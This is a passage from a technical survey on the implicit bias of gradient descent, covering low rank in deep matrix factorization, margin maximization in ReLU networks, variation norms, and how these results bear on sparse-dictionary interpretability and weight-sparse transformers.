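| 1 | constant | 0.50 |
| 2 | proportional to σ | 0.032 |
| 3 | proportional to σ^(4/3) | 0.006 |
| 4 | proportional to σ^(3/2) | 0.004 |

For two layers, the logarithm of the first singular value rises twice as fast as that of the second, so while the first grows by a factor of 1,000, the second grows by √1000, or about 32. For three layers, σ^(−1/3) falls at the rate g. While it falls from 10 to 1 for the first singular value, it falls half as far for the second, from 10 to 5.5, which corresponds to σ = 5.5⁻³, or about 0.006. However large the first singular value grew, the second would stay below 5⁻³ = 0.008, whereas with two layers it would keep growing.

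As in diagonal networks, smaller starting values shrink the leftover second singular value much more with three layers than with two. When both singular values start at one millionth, the second ends at 0.001 with two layers and at about 0.000008 with three. It never reaches exactly zero, so the result has low effective rank but is still full rank.

In actual training, the singular vectors also rotate. Arora and colleagues showed that they can stop rotating only when they align with the singular vectors of the gradient. The equation describes growth along directions that depend on the data, which need not be the coordinate axes. So the bias toward low rank, unlike the L1 bias of a diagonal network, gives no reason to expect individual units to be zero.

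Their experiments tested matrix completion on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many observed entries, factorizations of every depth recovered the matrix. With few observed entries, factorizations with three or four layers did much better than those with two. In these harder cases, the factorizations had a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and the difference was greater for three layers than for two. Smaller initial weights lowered the effective rank further with two layers and made no visible difference with three.

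This is hard to reconcile with the conjecture, because Arora and colleagues also extended the theorem on commuting measurements to any number of layers. In that special case, the limit has the smallest nuclear norm regardless of depth. The extended theorem also shows that deeper networks do not, in general, minimize Σ σᵣᵖ with p below 1, which favors zeros more strongly than the nuclear norm. In some commuting problems, the limit is not even a local minimum of such a sum.

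The growth equation assumes infinitely small steps. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues, 2021) proved a similar result for finite steps when the target is symmetric, every entry is observed and all factors start at a small multiple of the identity. In one run, with a target whose nonzero eigenvalues were 10, 5 and 1, the product of the factors paused near the best approximations of rank 1, 2 and 3 in turn. When every entry is observed, only one matrix has zero loss, so the bias affects the order of learning but not the final answer, and getting a matrix of lower rank than the target requires stopping early. When entries are missing, training may fit the data before the later directions have grown.

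### Solutions whose norm grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a problem in which low norm and low rank require opposite choices. A 2 × 2 matrix has a missing top-left entry x, and its other entries are known:

W = [x, 1; 1, 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Every solution has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2. As x grows, however, one singular value goes to infinity and the other to zero.

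| Missing entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.30, 0.30 | 3.6 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10.10, 0.10 | 10.2 | 1.06 |

Minimizing the nuclear norm gives x = 0, and minimizing any other norm also keeps x bounded. Lowering the effective rank toward 1 requires x to grow without limit.

Gradient flow makes the top-left entry x grow if the determinant of the product matrix starts out positive. By the growth equation, a singular value slows down as it approaches zero and never crosses it, so the determinant keeps its initial sign. A positive determinant means that x times the bottom-right entry exceeds the product of the other two entries. As training fits the data, the product of those two entries approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches zero, so x must go to infinity. Razin and Cohen proved that every norm then grows at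 least in proportion to 1/√ℓ, while the effective rank falls toward 1. This holds for any depth of two or more, and a random start has a positive determinant with probability one half.

The exact zero in the corner makes the example extreme, but the conflict remains when that entry is nonzero. If the known corner entry is 0.1, the matrix has rank 1 at x = 10, where its nuclear norm is 10.1, but the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.1, where it is 2. From a start with positive determinant, x cannot end below 10.

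In practice, the missing entry followed the predicted curve for a while as the loss fell, then diverged from it. Smaller steps, smaller initial weights, greater depth and balanced factors all strengthened the effect. Balance matters because the proof relies on the determinant keeping its sign. Chou and colleagues showed that if one factor starts slightly smaller than the rest, an eigenvalue of the product can change sign during training.

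The nuclear-norm conjecture assumes that a limit exists, so a diverging solution doesn't strictly refute it. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) gave a counterexample with a finite solution in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. Their symmetric 4 × 4 matrix has an upper-right block [1, 100; 100, x], with x and the two diagonal blocks unknown. A rank-2 completion with x = 1 has the minimum nuclear norm, 400. Gradient flow from infinitesimal weights instead finds a rank-1 completion with x = 10,000 and nuclear norm 20,002.

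Razin and Cohen concluded that rank minimization is probably a more useful description of the implicit bias than norm minimization, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) repeats this view. But an efficient training procedure can't minimize rank on every problem, because finding the lowest-rank solution is computationally hard in the worst case.

### The greedy account and its limits

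Li and colleagues proposed a more specific description, an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning. For symmetric products UUᵀ, it works as follows:

1. Start with the zero matrix.
2. Find the direction in which a small addition lowers the loss fastest. This is the eigenvector of −∇ℓ(W) with the largest eigenvalue.
3. Add a tiny rank-one piece in that direction, and run gradient descent with the rank limited to its new value until the gradient vanishes.
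4. If −∇ℓ(W) still has a positive eigenvalue, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Gradient flow imitates this algorithm because of how it behaves near zero, where the gradient is almost constant. The factor U then follows dU/dt = QU, with Q = −∇ℓ(0), so its component along each eigenvector of Q grows exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. The component with the largest eigenvalue soon becomes much larger than the others, as in power iteration, the standard method for finding a leading eigenvector. After the resulting rank-one matrix stops improving, the same process repeats among the remaining directions.

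The match requires infinitesimal initial weights and a single largest eigenvalue at every stage. If the target is the identity matrix and every entry is observed, all eigenvalues are equal and all directions grow together, so the rank does not rise one step at a time. For three or more layers, Li and colleagues proved the match only for an identity start and the early part of training, though the initial weights don't have to be nearly as small.

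Diagonal linear networks can violate the greedy rule even when their initial weights are infinitesimal. One such case has two training examples: input (1, 0, 0.8) with target 5, and input (0, 1, 0.5) with target 1. The three coefficients' initial correlations with the errors are 5, 1 and 4.5, so the first coefficient becomes active, rises to 5 and fits the first example. The other two then have correlations of 1 and 0.5. A greedy method would activate the second coefficient next and end at (5, 1, 0), whose L1 norm is 6.

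The diagonal network activates the third coefficient instead, because its scores include past correlations. If the first coefficient became active at a score of 1, the second and third had scores of 0.2 and 0.9 at that moment. The third is only 0.1 short of 1, so it reaches 1 before the second does, despite its lower current correlation. Training ends at (3.4, 0, 2), with an L1 norm of 5.4, the smallest possible.

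In matrix factorization this head start is usually lost. When the gradient changes after a stage of training, its new eigenvectors are generally mixtures of the old ones, so the largest leftover component contributes to all of them. The new directions therefore begin the next stage at comparable sizes, and their current growth rates determine which one becomes large first. With diagonal or commuting measurements the directions never mix, so every component keeps its head start. This explains why the nuclear-norm theorem holds for commuting measurements although the conjecture fails in general.

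### Exact rank and delayed generalization

Small leftover singular values remain a practical problem for the standard factorization. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization in a New Architecture*, completed a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 3 from 900 entries. After a million steps, the standard product UUᵀ was only approximately low-rank. Smaller initial weights brought it closer to low rank, but the step size had no clear effect.

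They then trained a product UDUᵀ, with a nonnegative diagonal matrix D and an upper limit on the norm of U. This version reached rank exactly 3 for every starting scale and step size they tried. With noisy data it still gave a truly low-rank matrix, though of slightly higher rank. Hou and colleagues proved that both versions have the same stationary products, so the difference must come from the training path. However, the more reliable bias of their version comes from an explicit constraint that ordinary networks do not have.

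Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, connect depth with grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later. They trained a 10 × 10 matrix without factoring it, using 70 measurements of a rank-2 target and adding a small multiple of the nuclear norm to the loss. Training first fit the measurements and then slowly removed the unneeded singular values, smallest first, until it recovered the target. The delay between fitting the measurements and recovering the target was inversely proportional to the step size times the strength of the penalty. An L2 penalty on the matrix also produced a sudden drop in test error, but training with it never recovered the target.

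Notsawo and colleagues found that depth can replace the penalty for sparse vectors, since a diagonal linear network started from small values recovered the vector without one. Adding factors reduced the number of measurements needed but lengthened training. Factored models that started from large values and used a little weight decay showed grokking, which is consistent with weight decay on the factors acting as a sparsity penalty on their product.

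### Low rank in nonlinear networks

The growth equation requires the layers to multiply into a single matrix, and they don't in ordinary networks, which apply a nonlinear function between layers. A few nonlinear models still reduce to a factorization. For example, a network that squares its hidden units and adds them up computes Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)² = xᵀWᵀWx, where wᵢ are the rows of W, so its output is linear in WᵀW. Gissin and colleagues showed that with a slightly modified loss, the singular values of WᵀW follow the same equation as in a two-layer factorization.

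Razin and Cohen also experimented with tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of outer products of vectors that sum to it. Factorizing a tensor corresponds to training a type of convolutional network whose nonlinearity is multiplication. Gradient descent from small weights tended to find low-rank tensors, although they had no proof of this.

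Most practical networks use nonlinearities such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) proved that the low-rank bias of linear networks doesn't always extend to ReLU networks. With two-layer ReLU networks and the squared loss, gradient flow can fail to find weights of even approximately minimal rank, and this happens for most datasets of two examples.

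They also proved positive results for sufficiently deep ReLU networks when the trained network has the smallest weight norm among those that fit the data. Weight decay favors such networks. Very long training with a classification loss can also favor them, though gradient flow may reach only a stationary point of the norm minimization problem rather than its global minimum.

For linear networks, the identity that links weight decay on two factors to the nuclear norm extends to any depth. If a matrix with singular values σᵣ is written as a product of N factors, the smallest sum of the factors' squared Frobenius norms is N Σᵣ σᵣ^(2/N). As N grows, σᵣ^(2/N) approaches 1 for every nonzero σᵣ, so the average per layer approaches the rank. A singular value of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to this average with two layers, 0.63 with 20 and 0.95 with 200.

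Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, extended this limit to ReLU networks. The smallest squared parameter norm that can represent a function, divided by the number of layers, converges to a notion of rank for nonlinear functions. This rank is at most the smallest k for which the function can be computed by reducing its input to k numbers and then computing the output from them. If the dataset is fixed and the network is deep enough, the minimum-norm solution has a rank of about 1 even if the true function has a higher rank. The range of depths that gives the correct rank grows with the number of examples. Like the positive results of Timor and colleagues, these results describe the minimum-norm solution and do not show that gradient descent finds it.

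*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh et al., 2021) measured the effective rank of the features that networks computed from their inputs. Deeper networks, both linear and nonlinear, had features of lower effective rank. The difference was already present at random initialization and persisted across training methods. Huh and colleagues suspect that a larger share of weight settings gives low-rank features in deeper networks. If so, part of what looks like an implicit bias of gradient descent comes from the architecture.

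These measurements are of activations, so they are more relevant to the dictionary hypothesis than the theorems on weights are. But they indicate that the inputs share a few directions, whereas the hypothesis requires many directions, with only a few active on each input.

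## Two-layer networks and the bias toward few active neurons

A network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its neurons' outputs. The sum is sparse if only a few neurons have nonzero weights. The theorems that come closest to proving a bias toward sparse sums concern classification, where the weights grow without bound and only their direction converges. These theorems therefore describe margins rather than interpolating solutions.

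### The maximum-margin direction

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the basic result for linear classifiers. Multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, so that a weight vector w classifies example n correctly when w·xₙ is positive. If some w classifies every example correctly, gradient descent with the logistic loss follows

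w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every n. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction, because finding the shortest vector with outputs of at least 1 amounts to fixing the length and making the smallest output as large as possible.

The result depends on the exponential tail of the loss. Once an example is well on the correct side, its weight in the gradient is about exp(−w·xₙ). With w close to ŵ log t, an example with ŵ·xₙ = 1 has weight 1/t and an example with ŵ·xₙ = 2 has weight 1/t². After 1,000 steps these are 0.001 and 0.000001, so in the long run only the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors, change w. The limit is therefore a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients, the condition that identifies ŵ. Nacson, Savarese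 and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found the same limit for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails.

For a single example (1, 2) with label +1, ŵ is (0.2, 0.4), which isn't sparse and points the same way as the regression solution (0.4, 0.8). Maximizing the margin for a fixed L1 norm would give the sparse direction (0, 1). Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent finds maximum L1 margins and that adaptive methods such as Adam have a bias different from both.

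The loss falls like 1/t, much faster than the error in the direction, which falls like 1/log t. Halving the error reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

### Homogeneous networks and KKT points

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying every parameter by c > 0 multiplies the output by cᴸ for some fixed L. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property, with L equal to its number of layers. Let θ be all the parameters, and let qₙ(θ) be the network's output on example n times that example's label. Larger parameters inflate the smallest qₙ, so Lyu and Li divide it by ‖θ‖ᴸ to get a normalized margin.

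They proved that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. Any direction to which the parameters converge is that of a KKT point of the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to qₙ(θ) ≥ 1 for every n.

For ReLU networks the proof covers gradient flow. For gradient descent with finite steps it needs smooth activation functions.

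A KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, is a θ that satisfies the constraints and the equation

θ = Σₙ λₙ ∇qₙ(θ), with λₙ ≥ 0, and λₙ = 0 unless qₙ(θ) = 1.

To first order, no small move from a KKT point reduces the norm of θ without violating a constraint. For a linear classifier, this makes the point the optimum. In a network, the constraints are not convex, so a KKT point, like a point where a gradient vanishes, may be a minimum or a saddle.

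*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example where gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point that does not minimize the norm. The data are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1, and the network has two ReLU neurons. Suppose the first neuron is initially active on both points and has a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither. The second neuron has a zero gradient and never changes. The first neuron's weights grow without limit, and after the network is rescaled to margin 1, they are (0, 2) incoming and 2 outgoing, for a squared norm of 8. If each neuron were instead active on a different data point, the network could reach the same margin with a squared norm of about 3.9.

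In this example the solution with one active neuron has the larger norm, so a smaller norm doesn't always mean fewer active neurons. The trap is uncommon here, because if the directions of the initial weights are uniformly random, the required configuration has a probability of about 0.6 percent, counting both orders of the two neurons. But when the two data points point in more nearly opposite directions, the resulting norm can exceed the minimum by any factor.

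Vardi and colleagues found that the guarantees depend heavily on the architecture:

- Fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum.
- Two-layer diagonal linear networks reach it if no hidden neuron has zero weights in the limit. A coefficient of exactly zero requires such a neuron, so this guarantee leaves out exactly sparse limits.
- Two-layer ReLU networks reach at least a local optimum if every hidden neuron receives a nonzero input on every training example.

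With three or more layers, even a diagonal linear network can miss a sparse solution. For the input (1, 1), a three-layer diagonal network whose weights all start at 1 keeps its two coefficients equal. At margin 1 they are (½, ½), with a squared parameter norm of about 3.8, while (1, 0) needs only 3. This example relies on a perfectly symmetric start, which random weights would not give. *The Implicit Bias of Depth: From Neural Collapse to Softmax Codes* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) proved that the margin problem for deep linear classifiers with several classes can have multiple local optima. The KKT theorem alone doesn't determine which of them training reaches.

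Lyu and Li also measured the margin in convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. With a constant step size, the margin kept growing after the network had fitted the data, but was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. By then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to represent. Practical training stops long before this, so the direction of the weights may still be far from any KKT point.

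### From a squared norm to an L1 norm over neurons

The margin problem minimizes the squared L2 norm of the weights, which in plain linear models spreads weight out. In a two-layer network the same norm favors sparsity, by the argument that turned weight decay on two factors into an L1 penalty. Write the network as

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ [wⱼ·x]₊,

where [z]₊ is the ReLU of z. Multiplying wⱼ by a positive number c and dividing vⱼ by c leaves the function unchanged, but it changes the neuron's cost, ½(vⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²). As with two factors, the cost is lowest when the incoming and outgoing weights have the same size, and it is then |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖. For example, a neuron with ‖w‖ = 1 and v = 4 costs 8.5. Rescaled to ‖w‖ = 2 and v = 2, it computes the same function and costs 4.

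Let uⱼ be the direction of wⱼ, a vector of length 1, and let aⱼ = vⱼ‖wⱼ‖. The function becomes f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ [uⱼ·x]₊, and the smallest possible cost is Σⱼ |aⱼ|, an L1 norm with one entry per neuron. Unlike in a diagonal network, the directions uⱼ are also trainable, so minimizing the cost means choosing from every possible direction.

The variation norm of a function is the smallest Σ|aⱼ| among all combinations of neurons that produce it. For functions that require infinitely many neurons, an integral replaces the sum. The set of all possible neurons is like the dictionary in sparse coding, and the weights aⱼ are like a sparse code, except that the weights are the same for every input.

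Gradient flow balances the layers by itself. It changes vⱼ² and ‖wⱼ‖² at the same rate, which is twice the sum over examples of the neuron's output times the rate at which the loss would fall if the network's output on that example increased. The difference vⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² therefore keeps its initial value. With a classification loss, if a neuron's weights grow without limit, this difference becomes negligible relative to their squared size, whatever the starting weights.

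### Infinitely wide networks

A finite network can get stuck if no neuron points in a useful direction. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, avoid this by taking the number of neurons to infinity, with initial directions that cover the whole sphere. Each neuron's squared size grows in proportion to itself, at a rate set by how much its direction would increase the margin. Diagonal networks have the same compound growth, but here the neurons can also rotate as they grow.

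They proved that if training converges in direction, the limit has the largest margin among all functions with variation norm at most 1. This is a global optimum, not just a KKT point. The theorem has several conditions:

- The loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.
- The network can fit arbitrary labels on the training inputs.
- The activation function is smooth enough, which admits the squared ReLU but not the ReLU itself.
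- The normalized distribution of neurons converges, and so do the relative weights of the examples in the gradient.

Chizat and Bach left the convergence condition as an open question. They have a partial result for ReLU networks, but say one of its assumptions is arguably too strong. For finite networks, the margin approaches the optimum as both width and training time go to infinity, but the theorem gives no rate for either. Berthier wrote in 2026 that researchers still don't know how to describe the implicit regularization of networks more complex than diagonal linear ones.

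The L1 norm appears only when both layers contribute to a neuron's strength. If the first layer stays at its random values, each coefficient is a single trainable number, and training leads to the maximum-margin solution for an L2 norm. If the directions stay fixed but each neuron's strength is the square of a trainable number, the model is a diagonal linear network whose inputs are the neurons' outputs.

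| Trainable parts | Norm in the margin problem | Available neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | L2 | Fixed random directions |
| Squared strength of each neuron | L1 | Fixed random directions |
| Both layers, infinite width | L1 (variation norm) | Every direction |

Chizat and Bach compared training both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units to training only the output layer. The first two input coordinates placed each point in one of nine small disks, each disk was randomly assigned a class, and the remaining coordinates were noise. Training both layers gave lower average test error over 20 runs. When the inputs had only the two informative coordinates, training both layers gave class boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth curves.

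Their generalization bounds also favor training both layers. Both bounds contain a power of the ratio of the inputs' maximum length to the distance between the classes. If two of 15 coordinates determine the class, the exponent is about 2.5 when both layers train and about 9 when only the output layer does. This advantage comes from neurons that turn toward the few informative input directions. It depends on the data having such directions, just as the advantage of the L1 norm in regression depends on sparse true coefficients.

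In another run with very large initial weights and small steps, the network first approached the classifier that a kernel method would give, and only later the one with the maximum variation-norm margin.

### How many neurons an optimal solution needs

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, note the well-known result that for N training examples, some network of minimum L1 norm has at most N + 1 hidden units, even when the number of units allowed is unlimited.

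The argument relies mainly on linear algebra. Each neuron has a list of N outputs, one for each training example. More than N such lists are always linearly dependent, so the strengths of the neurons can shift together without changing the network's output on any training example. At least one such shift doesn't raise the total strength, and continuing it eventually brings some neuron's strength to zero. We can then remove that neuron and repeat the argument until at most N neurons remain. The extra unit in the bound allows for a constant term.

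With 50,000 training images and a single output, the bound is 50,001 neurons, so it doesn't constrain a layer with a few thousand units. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so a bound of this kind doesn't constrain them either. The argument also shows only that some sparse optimum exists, and gradient descent may reach another solution with the same norm and more neurons.

A neuron can be duplicated without changing the network's function or its norm. Suppose a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v is replaced by two copies with weights w/√2 and v/√2. Each copy produces half the original output and has half the squared norm, so both totals stay the same. A network with 1,000 active neurons can therefore have the same norm as a network with one. If the norm favors any kind of sparsity, it is a small number of distinct weight directions, and the number of active neurons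 is a poor measure of that.

### Kinks and bias terms

For functions of a single input, it is possible to see exactly what the norm favors. Each ReLU neuron adds a kink, a point where the slope of the function jumps. Savarese and colleagues let each neuron have a bias term, which sets the position of its kink, and left the biases out of the norm. They proved that the minimum norm of a function f is

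max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change in slope, and each kink adds the size of its jump in slope. Joining the data points with straight lines and choosing suitable slopes at the two ends always gives a function of minimum norm.

It is often not the only one. Suppose the data are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The slope must rise from 0 to 2, and how it rises between x = 1 and x = 2 doesn't matter as long as the average slope there is 1. The table compares three functions that fit all four points.

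| Function between x = 1 and x = 2 | Neurons needed | Norm without biases | Norm with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, with kinks at 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.65 |
| One kink at 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.61 |
| Parabola (x − 1)² | Infinitely many | 2 | 3.62 |

When the norm excludes bias terms, one neuron and infinitely many distinct neurons can have the same norm. Savarese and colleagues saw this freedom when they trained networks of 20 and 100 hidden units to fit ten points with a tiny weight penalty. Both networks reached the minimum norm but computed different functions.

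Including the biases in the penalty breaks the tie. A neuron with incoming weight w and bias b has its kink at x = −b/w, and the balancing argument now gives a penalty of |v|√(w² + b²), which is the size of the jump in slope times √(1 + x²). Because √(1 + x²) is convex, two upward kinks have a larger penalty than a single kink at their weighted average position with the same total jump. Merging the two kinks changes the function only between them, so the network still fits the data if no data point lies there.

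Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the Biases in Norm Regularisation Enforces Sparsity*, proved that with this weighting the minimum-norm function through one-dimensional data is unique and has few kinks. In the example, the one-kink function has the smallest norm of the three, but the parabola's norm is less than half a percent larger. That difference might be too small to determine which of the two a finite training run reaches.

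The implicit bias of gradient flow corresponds to the norm that includes the bias terms. Chizat and Bach treat a bias term as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so it counts toward the norm like any other weight. Soudry and colleagues make the same point about the constant term of a linear classifier. Weight decay that exempts the bias terms instead penalizes the norm without them, which allows the tie.

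With several inputs, the kink of a neuron becomes a crease along a line, plane or hyperplane. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) relates the minimum norm to an L1 norm. This L1 norm is taken after applying a power of the Laplacian to the function and then the Radon transform, which integrates the result over each hyperplane. Roughly, it measures the total amount of creasing over all hyperplanes. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, posed a fitting problem with a penalty of this type over functions in general, not just neural networks, and showed that finite two-layer networks are among its solutions.

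### Leaky ReLU networks with two directions

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, studied two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive factor γ instead of setting them to zero. They proved that when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another, as high-dimensional inputs often are, gradient flow with a classification loss ends at a first-layer weight matrix of rank at most two, regardless of the network's width.

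The KKT equation shows why when the inputs are exactly orthogonal. For the incoming weights of neuron j, it becomes

wⱼ = vⱼ Σₙ λₙ yₙ sₙⱼ xₙ,

where yₙ is the label and sₙⱼ is 1 if the neuron's input on example n is positive and γ if it is negative. Taking the product with xₙ removes every other example from the sum, so wⱼ·xₙ has the same sign as vⱼyₙ. This means that sₙⱼ depends only on the label and on the sign of vⱼ. All neurons with positive outgoing weights therefore share one direction, and all those with negative outgoing weights share another.

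Frei and colleagues also proved that the limit is a true maximum-margin solution and that its decision boundary is linear. When gradient descent starts from a small enough random initialization, the first step sharply reduces the stable rank, which then stays low. The theorem does not bound the number of active neurons. A network with 1,000 hidden units can end with every unit's weights pointing in one of two directions. Nearly all of these units still respond to every input, because a leaky ReLU outputs zero only when its input is exactly zero.

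## Sparse parameters, sparse activations and the assumptions behind the theorems

At least four different things in a network can be sparse, and a proof about one of them rarely carries over to another.

| What can be mostly zero | Changes with the input? | Theorems that favor zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients β of the learned function | No | Diagonal linear networks (L1 norm) |
| Weights of the neurons in a hidden layer | No | Infinitely wide two-layer networks (variation norm) |
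| Activations of the units on one input | Yes | None of those above |
| Entries of the dictionary code f on one input | Yes | None of those above |

The dictionary hypothesis is about the code f. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state its sparsity condition as

Pr(fᵢ(x) = 0) ≥ S for every feature i,

where x is a random input and S is close to 1. With 10,000 features and S = 0.99, at most 100 features are active on an average input. A feature can be zero on 99 percent of inputs and still be essential on the rest, whereas a coefficient βᵢ that is zero has no effect on any input. Tang and colleagues assume this condition in order to study methods for finding dictionaries. They don't derive it from how networks learn.

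In a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each input, setting a coefficient to zero empties a whole row. The dictionary hypothesis requires every column to be mostly empty, but every row can still have some entries.

### Two counterexamples

A function with sparse coefficients can use the same coordinates on every input. Suppose a linear predictor has coefficients β = (3, 0, 0, −2). On the input (1, 4, 2, 1), the terms βᵢxᵢ are (3, 0, 0, −2), and on (2, 1, 5, 3) they are (6, 0, 0, −6). Only the first and last coordinates ever contribute. If we delete the other two, the predictions stay the same, but the smaller predictor is not sparse because both of its terms are nonzero on both inputs.

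In the other direction, a matrix without a single zero can produce very sparse codes. Take the matrix with rows

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1),

and suppose that every input is one of these rows. The rows are at right angles to one another, so multiplying the matrix by the second row, for example, gives (0, 4, 0, 0). Each input activates one entry out of four. The same construction works with 1,024 rows, where more than a million nonzero weights produce codes with one active entry in 1,024. All the singular values of such a matrix are equal, so its effective rank is as high as possible. The codes are sparse even though the weights are neither sparse nor low-rank.

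This sparsity depends on the inputs as well as the weights. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) activates all four entries of the small matrix's output.

An argument from sparse weights to sparse activations therefore needs a premise about the inputs. One sufficient premise is that a layer's inputs are already sparse in the same coordinates as its weights. If each input coordinate is nonzero 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, then a unit with m nonzero incoming weights is nonzero with probability 1 − 0.99ᵐ, barring exact cancellations. This is 1 percent for one weight, 4 percent for four, 63 percent for 100 and almost 100 percent for 1,000. If training tended to produce units with few incoming weights, it would keep the activations sparse from one layer to the next.

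The same calculation applies to dictionary features, with features in place of coordinates and connections between features in place of weights. But then training would have to favor few connections between features, and the L1 theorem gives no reason to expect that because it concerns individual input coordinates. The premise also requires the sparsity to come from the data. Any one piece of text mentions only a few of the things text can be about, which might be why few features are active at once. The implicit bias would then help preserve sparsity already in the data.

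### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested what happens when a language model has to use few weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on Python code. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which its layers read from and add their results to. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which have one hidden layer, process each token separately.

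Gao and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step. After every update they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the share of weights allowed to be nonzero, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, though less strictly, by keeping only the largest quarter of the values at selected points in the network.

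To measure how compact the models' computations were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for a small circuit, a set of units and connections that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 units and nine connections. One of its neurons responds to opening quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string.

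For a fixed total number of weights, models with more zero weights had a higher loss, though larger models had a better trade-off between loss and circuit size. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. Part of this extra compute may be due to the training method, which left many neurons permanently inactive.

Allowing only 1 in 1,000 weights to be nonzero noticeably hurt performance, and the circuits in dense models were larger than those in the sparse ones. Both results suggest that ordinary training has no strong bias toward few nonzero weights. Training the sparse models on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made their circuits larger.

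These results are consistent with the theorems, which describe a bias toward sparse coefficients or low-rank products rather than sparse weight matrices. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ, for example, has no zero entries if u and v have none. The results are also compatible with the dictionary hypothesis, since reading or writing a feature direction spread over many coordinates takes many nonzero weights. But they rule out a simple argument for the hypothesis, that ordinary training makes the weights sparse and that this makes the activations sparse too.

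Gao and colleagues found some evidence that sparse weights lead to sparser activations. As they made the weights sparser, the kurtosis of the residual stream rose, which means that more of its variation came from a few large values. They had limited what the layers read from the residual stream and wrote to it, but not the stream itself. This fits the calculation above, in which units with fewer inputs are active less often. But the weight sparsity in these models came from a constraint, so the finding doesn't show that ordinary training would have the same effect.

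### Follow-up work on the sparse models

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly replicated, in models trained on simple stories, the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and on the third only some of them did. But Drori also found that the circuit search could produce circuits that the model doesn't use. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

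In another test, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 percent on a type of prompt that Drori had left out of the search, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training. But the 16-fold difference depends on the same kind of search, so it is less certain than it looks.

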